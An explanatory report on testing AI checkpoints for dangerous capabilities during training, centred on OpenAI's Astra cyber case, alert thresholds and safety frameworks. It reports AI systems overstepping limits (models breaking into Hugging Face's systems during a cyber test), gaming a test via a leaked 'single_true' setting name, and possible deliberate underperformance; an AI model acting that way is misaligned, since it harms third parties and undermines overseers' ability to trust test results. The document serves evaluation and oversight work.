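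In cybersecurity, models with equal component skills performed differently on whole attacks. The AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models with downloadable parameters on 70 separate tasks and on The Last Ones, a cyber range that tests a whole attack. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the separate tasks at all four levels of difficulty, but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the range. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the separate tasks but did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on the range. The testers consider the range results weaker evidence because they have few ranges. Stronger models had solved nearly all the separate tasks. Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time, but even its newer checkpoint failed to finish The Last Ones in four of ten attempts.

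A short calculation shows how little a common component reveals. Suppose 10% of models can carry out some dangerous task. A component skill is present in 95% of those models and in 80% of the others. By Bayes' rule,

P(dangerous | component present) = (0.95 × 0.10)/(0.95 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 11.7%

Finding the component raises the probability of the dangerous capability only from 10% to 11.7%, while not finding it lowers the probability to 2.7%. Tests for common components are therefore better for ruling out a dangerous capability than for detecting one.

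But a user can sometimes supply a missing component, as with sorting in the shopping-list example. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Anyone with access to the right papers could therefore supply the missing knowledge, although they might not need the model.

The objection is weaker within a single training run. Even a skill that every finished model has was absent at some point in training, and when it appeared might help predict a later skill. Comparing finished models can't test this, but a developer could give a series of checkpoints the same light fine-tuning and test each one on separate skills and on a short cyber range. The ability to sustain a long attack deserves particular attention because it is harder to supply in a prompt than a missing fact. It is also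 the component that a pretraining checkpoint is least able to show without further training.

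## Tests during training at AI companies and what rules ask for

Only the companies that train the strongest models can test those models' checkpoints, so outsiders depend on what the companies publish. Like case reports in medicine, these accounts can establish that something happened once, but not how often it happens. Each company also has an interest in looking careful. One of the more detailed recent accounts concerns GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model whose cyber skills led the company to delay some of its own work. It shows that tests can reveal a worrying capability before release, but not that anyone predicted it during training.

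### OpenAI's Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets two levels of concern, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not rated any of its earlier models above High.

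On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a still unreleased model, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It based this on tests from the previous few days and on expert judgement. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and testing, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security standards.

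On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it did smaller-scale training and testing. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and reported that it had restarted the large run on 28 August. It released the model on 3 September and summarized the risks in *Safety overview* (2026).

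It is hard to tell how much of this slowdown the capability tests caused. Shortly before the alarm, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cyber test. In its September account, OpenAI says the two-week pause came after that incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had already spoken of slower testing earlier in the week of 7 August. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI denying that the new safeguards were a direct reaction to the incident. Fortune adds that the Preparedness Framework committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level.

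The two-week pause is therefore weak evidence that a capability test can stop training. The 7 August restrictions are better evidence, because OpenAI tied them directly to Astra's test results.

### Which versions OpenAI tested

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, does not identify the checkpoint or date of the company's own cyber tests. It is more specific about some outside testers. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days with a near-final version. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, received a pre-release checkpoint and a version without the usual refusals in biology. "Checkpoint" here seems to mean a version close to release rather than one from the middle of training.

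OpenAI ran at least one dangerous-capability test on interim checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In this test of biological design, the model was given sets of five proteins and had to identify any that would bind to a target. Each set contained exactly one, but the test was not meant to reveal this. Some checkpoints inferred it from the name of a setting in the test software, which included "single_true". OpenAI is retiring the test, partly for this reason. A developer who saw scores rise at those checkpoints could have mistaken the use of a leaked clue for progress in biology.

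The company also tracked some measures during Astra's training, such as how often the model's written reasoning mentioned grading or monitoring. It could presumably have tracked cyber scores the same way, and may have done so privately, but the system card doesn't show how those scores changed during training.

OpenAI built a new cyber test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, because Astra might have seen the flaws used in an older test during training. The new flaws became public between June and August 2026, so the test can't have been complete before August. OpenAI also says it gathered more evidence after its first assessment. The test therefore probably helped to confirm the alarm rather than raise it.

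### A direct test of the capability

OpenAI did not name the tests that raised the alarm on 7 August. Those in the system card mostly measure whether a model can carry out an attack or a large part of one. Irregular, a security company, ran the last two tests in this table, which compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
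| Sandbox Bench | Break into software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

SRE-Bench comes closest to testing a component skill. Sol could already do most of it but broke into only one of the 22 targets in Sandbox Bench. This is consistent with the component skill coming first, but Sol and Astra are two released models rather than checkpoints from one training run. Sol's SRE-Bench score also couldn't be used to tell how soon the other skills would follow.

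ExploitBench, a test based on 41 known flaws in V8, gives credit for partial progress. It divides an attack into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own program. For each flaw, the score is

- 100%, if any of five attempts runs the attacker's program
- (number of different steps completed)/16, otherwise

This score, like the step counts on cyber ranges, can rise well before the first complete attack. OpenAI reports a result only for the released model, which scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. It warns that exposure to old flaws may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that.

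The strongest evidence for the Critical rating comes from trials in which experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser that turned out to lack some of its usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

OpenAI describes only these two targets in any detail, although its definition of Critical refers to "many" systems. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. The findings don't contradict each other, because the targets and conditions differed, but the rating depends on expert judgement as well as test scores.

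The alarm came 25 days before OpenAI confirmed the rating and 27 days before it released the model, which was enough time to add safeguards. Astra probably had the capability by the time of the alarm, because the tests measured what it could already do, and no published evidence shows that it was below the Critical level on 7 August and above it later.

OpenAI had an earlier warning in February, about six months before the alarm over Astra, when it released its first model rated High in cybersecurity. That rating gave the company time to prepare, but the company couldn't tell from it when the next model would become Critical.

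### Thresholds below the danger level

A company can get more warning by setting an alert threshold below the level it considers dangerous. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls the dangerous levels "critical capability levels" and provides for "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold. A model that reaches the threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level, and that revisions over the following months might reach it. The warning therefore concerned later versions of the model rather than later checkpoints in the same training run.

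The threshold has to allow for both growth and measurement error:

alert threshold = danger level − largest expected rise before the next test − allowance for error

Suppose a score of 60% is dangerous, scores rise by at most 10 points between tests, and the standard error is 3 points. With a margin of two standard errors, the alarm should go off at 60 − 10 − 6 = 44%. Testing twice as often would halve the expected rise and move the threshold up to 49%, which would reduce false alarms. But no such threshold works for a skill that jumps from 0 to 80% between two tests. For that skill, the developer needs a measure that starts rising earlier, such as the number of steps completed in an attack.

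Companies have also tied the timing of tests to computing power. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods), even in the middle of a run, and at least every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from the same year, called for tests at every doubling. With either rule, the gaps between compute-based tests grow as a run goes on. In a steady 44-day run like that of the largest Olmo 3 model, a test a quarter of the way through would be followed by the next fourfold test only at the end, 33 days later. With doubling, the longest gap would be 22 days. Testing after a fixed number of tokens or days would avoid this problem.

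### Snapshots and the version that reaches users

Anthropic has reported tests on several versions of one model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, it tested six snapshots:

- an early one with minimal fine-tuning
- two "helpful-only" versions, which had no training to refuse harmful requests
- two candidates for release
- the final model

Testing several versions reduces the risk that refusals or an unlucky round of fine-tuning will hide a skill. But even the earliest snapshot had some fine-tuning, so the series mainly covers post-training and can't show when in pretraining the underlying knowledge appeared.

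A company can also publish results for a version it doesn't release. In the December 2024 system card for its o1 model, OpenAI reported dangerous-capability tests on a near-final checkpoint, while users received a later version. OpenAI said that both versions had the same base model and that the later training had made small improvements, including in following instructions and formats. It judged that the earlier results still applied.

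That may have been right for o1, but a model that follows instructions and formats more reliably can score higher on tests that require it to use tools or answer in a set form. A quick repeat of a few tests on the released version would have shown whether the scores had changed. Reports should state which version produced each result, how much training it had received, and what the company changed afterwards.

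### Leading indicators that are mostly averages

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes common practice among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several of the largest AI developers. It does not describe any single company. Some developers run quick tests throughout training to decide which models need closer study. The report calls these tests leading indicators, and its examples include perplexity and benchmark scores. A large departure from the pattern of earlier models can lead to closer tests and, if these confirm the concern, tighter security for the rest of the training run. An unexpectedly low score may also need investigation, because the test could be faulty or the model could be underperforming on purpose.

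This saves effort, but perplexity and most benchmarks are averages, so a rare dangerous skill may never trigger the closer test that would find it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically skip the closer tests for models they expect to stay well below the frontier on broad measures. That is reasonable if dangerous skills improve along with general ability, but it could miss a model that is ordinary overall but unusually good at one dangerous task.

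According to the report, some developers had also begun to explore an approach closer to tracing skills, using tests that split a difficult task into component skills or give credit for partial progress. Real-time dashboards of indicators were not yet established practice. The Forum cautions that nobody could reliably predict real-world capabilities from improvements on particular benchmarks, and that it was hard to extrapolate a model's final capabilities from early snapshots. Some methods tested in 2026 have improved such predictions for known benchmarks, but not yet for a dangerous skill that no model has shown.

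OpenAI uses one component skill in this way for a different risk, AI that speeds up AI research. The company thinks debugging may be an early sign of growing research ability, because bugs waste researchers' time and finding them needs no new infrastructure. OpenAI tested Astra on 41 real bugs that had taken its researchers hours or days to solve. Astra solved 32 of them (78.05%), which was still below the company's threshold for High concern. Plotting results from the same test across checkpoints and later models could show whether debugging does improve first.

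### What frameworks and laws require

Many companies have published policies on when they will test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do about the results. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practices from across the 12 policies would have scored 54%.

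These scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. They still matter for early warning, because a warning is of little use if nobody has decided in advance how to respond. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each measurable level of risk with the safeguards it requires, and pausing development or deployment if those safeguards aren't ready. They found that most companies instead used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including pausing development. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has broken a promise worded that way.

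California's SB-53 now requires large developers to publish these policies, including how they manage risks from models used only inside the company. A company that violates its own policy faces a fine of up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The threat of a fine could give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since a specific promise about testing checkpoints is easier to break.

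In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. The code's chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, asks companies to run lighter tests during development, such as automated ones, at trigger points that they define and justify in advance. A trigger point can be an amount of time, an amount of training compute or a stage of development. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their existing models has reached.

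The code therefore calls for tests during development and a forecast, but it lets companies choose the trigger points. It doesn't require a separate curve for each skill, and a company could meet the request for lighter tests with broad automated benchmarks. Whether the code helps detect a hidden skill will depend on which tests companies choose and how closely regulators examine those choices.

### Predicting each checkpoint in advance

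*Certified Safe* (2024) goes further and proposes that companies should need a regulator's permission to train the largest models in the United States. The proposal borrows from the way the country certifies aircraft, and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its procedure for checkpoints has four steps:

1. Before training, the company predicts the model's performance at several checkpoints, gives a range for each prediction, and explains its reasons.
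2. The regulator checks the reasoning and uses the predicted capabilities to set the safety and security measures for the run.
3. At each checkpoint, the company tests the model after fine-tuning or similar steps to bring out its abilities.
4. If a result falls outside its range, the company revises its later predictions. The regulator can require tighter security or pause the run.

The proposal describes an extreme case that could justify a pause, in which a model matches the best existing ones a third of the way through training and large gains are still expected. Companies would have reason to predict accurately, because predicting too high would bring unnecessary security costs and predicting too low could lead to a pause.

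This would produce a public or confidential record of predictions made before the result was known. Almost no such records exist today. Even if no run ever had to stop, a regulator could use the record over several runs to see which skills companies can forecast and which they repeatedly fail to forecast.

The weak point is the width of the ranges. The proposal allows large ranges for unusual models, and a range from 0 to 100% can never be wrong. Statisticians have a standard remedy, the interval score, which penalises width as well as misses:

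penalty = width of the range + (2/α) × (distance between the result and the range)

Here α is the share of results that should fall outside the ranges, and the distance is zero if the result falls inside. Suppose α is 10% and a checkpoint scores 45%. A company that predicted 20 to 40% gets a penalty of 20 + 20 × 5 = 120. One that predicted 0 to 100% gets 100, and one that predicted 30 to 50% gets 20. Companies would do best by giving ranges that reflect what they really expect.

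Even a realistic predicted range may be too wide to be useful. If a skill depends on the random seed as much as addition did in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the range would have to cover nearly the whole scale. *Certified Safe* also acknowledges that the forecasting methods it suggests may not detect newly emerging capabilities, so the predictions would need to cover specific dangerous skills as well as averages.

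### Cost, delay, secrecy and elicitation

Unlike automated tests, the tests that settled Astra's rating take too much time, computing power and expert attention to run often. The expert-led attacks on the browser and the operating system took up to 53 hours in all. Repeating them one after another at 20 checkpoints would take about 44 days, as long as the Olmo 3 run itself. Running them in parallel would save time but not computing power or the experts' attention. *Certified Safe* suggests running the least demanding tests very often, more demanding ones less often and the full set only at longer intervals. The least demanding tests then have to be sensitive enough to show when the more demanding ones are needed.

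Closer tests also take time. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons take days, and that studying whether a model removes the main obstacles to an attack takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Two weeks is almost a third of a 44-day run. A developer can pause the run and accept a delay that will have been unnecessary if the alarm was false, or continue and risk that the model passes the danger level before the results arrive.

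Testing can itself be dangerous. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a cyber test, and testing more checkpoints makes another such accident more likely unless the test environment is secure. In its August account, OpenAI said its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also reported that stricter security came at great cost and delayed research. Every checkpoint with similar skills would need the same monitoring and security, although a weak early checkpoint may need fewer precautions.

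Companies also have reasons to keep detailed results secret. A curve of cyber skill against training tokens could show competitors how a company trains its models, and detailed test results could help attackers. But without the curves, outsiders can't check whether an alarm came early or how many false alarms preceded it. Confidential reports to a regulator would solve part of this problem, but they would still depend on companies being honest. *Certified Safe* lists false test results from companies among the main difficulties of enforcement.

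The hardest practical problem may be eliciting each checkpoint's full ability, since the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model can do and what it shows on a test, can change during training. An early checkpoint may fail because it hasn't learned to use tools, and a late one because it has learned to refuse. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63.3% on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, but 90% when the company counted refusals and evasive answers as correct. The company's threshold for concern was 80%, so whether Astra crossed it depended on how those responses were counted.

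Counting refusals as correct gives a cautious upper limit on a model's ability, but if training teaches the model to refuse more questions, the adjusted score can rise even though the model has learned no biology. OpenAI attributes most of the large increases in some of Astra's biology scores to this effect.

The version of a model that doesn't refuse requests isn't always the strongest. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's helpful-only version did slightly better than the standard one at predicting how coronaviruses enter cells (0.45 against 0.42) and slightly worse at predicting how mutations change a protein (0.35 against 0.40). These differences are small and may be noise. Still, a developer who wants each checkpoint's best score on every test may have to fine-tune and test at least two versions of each checkpoint, or at least 40 models for 20 checkpoints.
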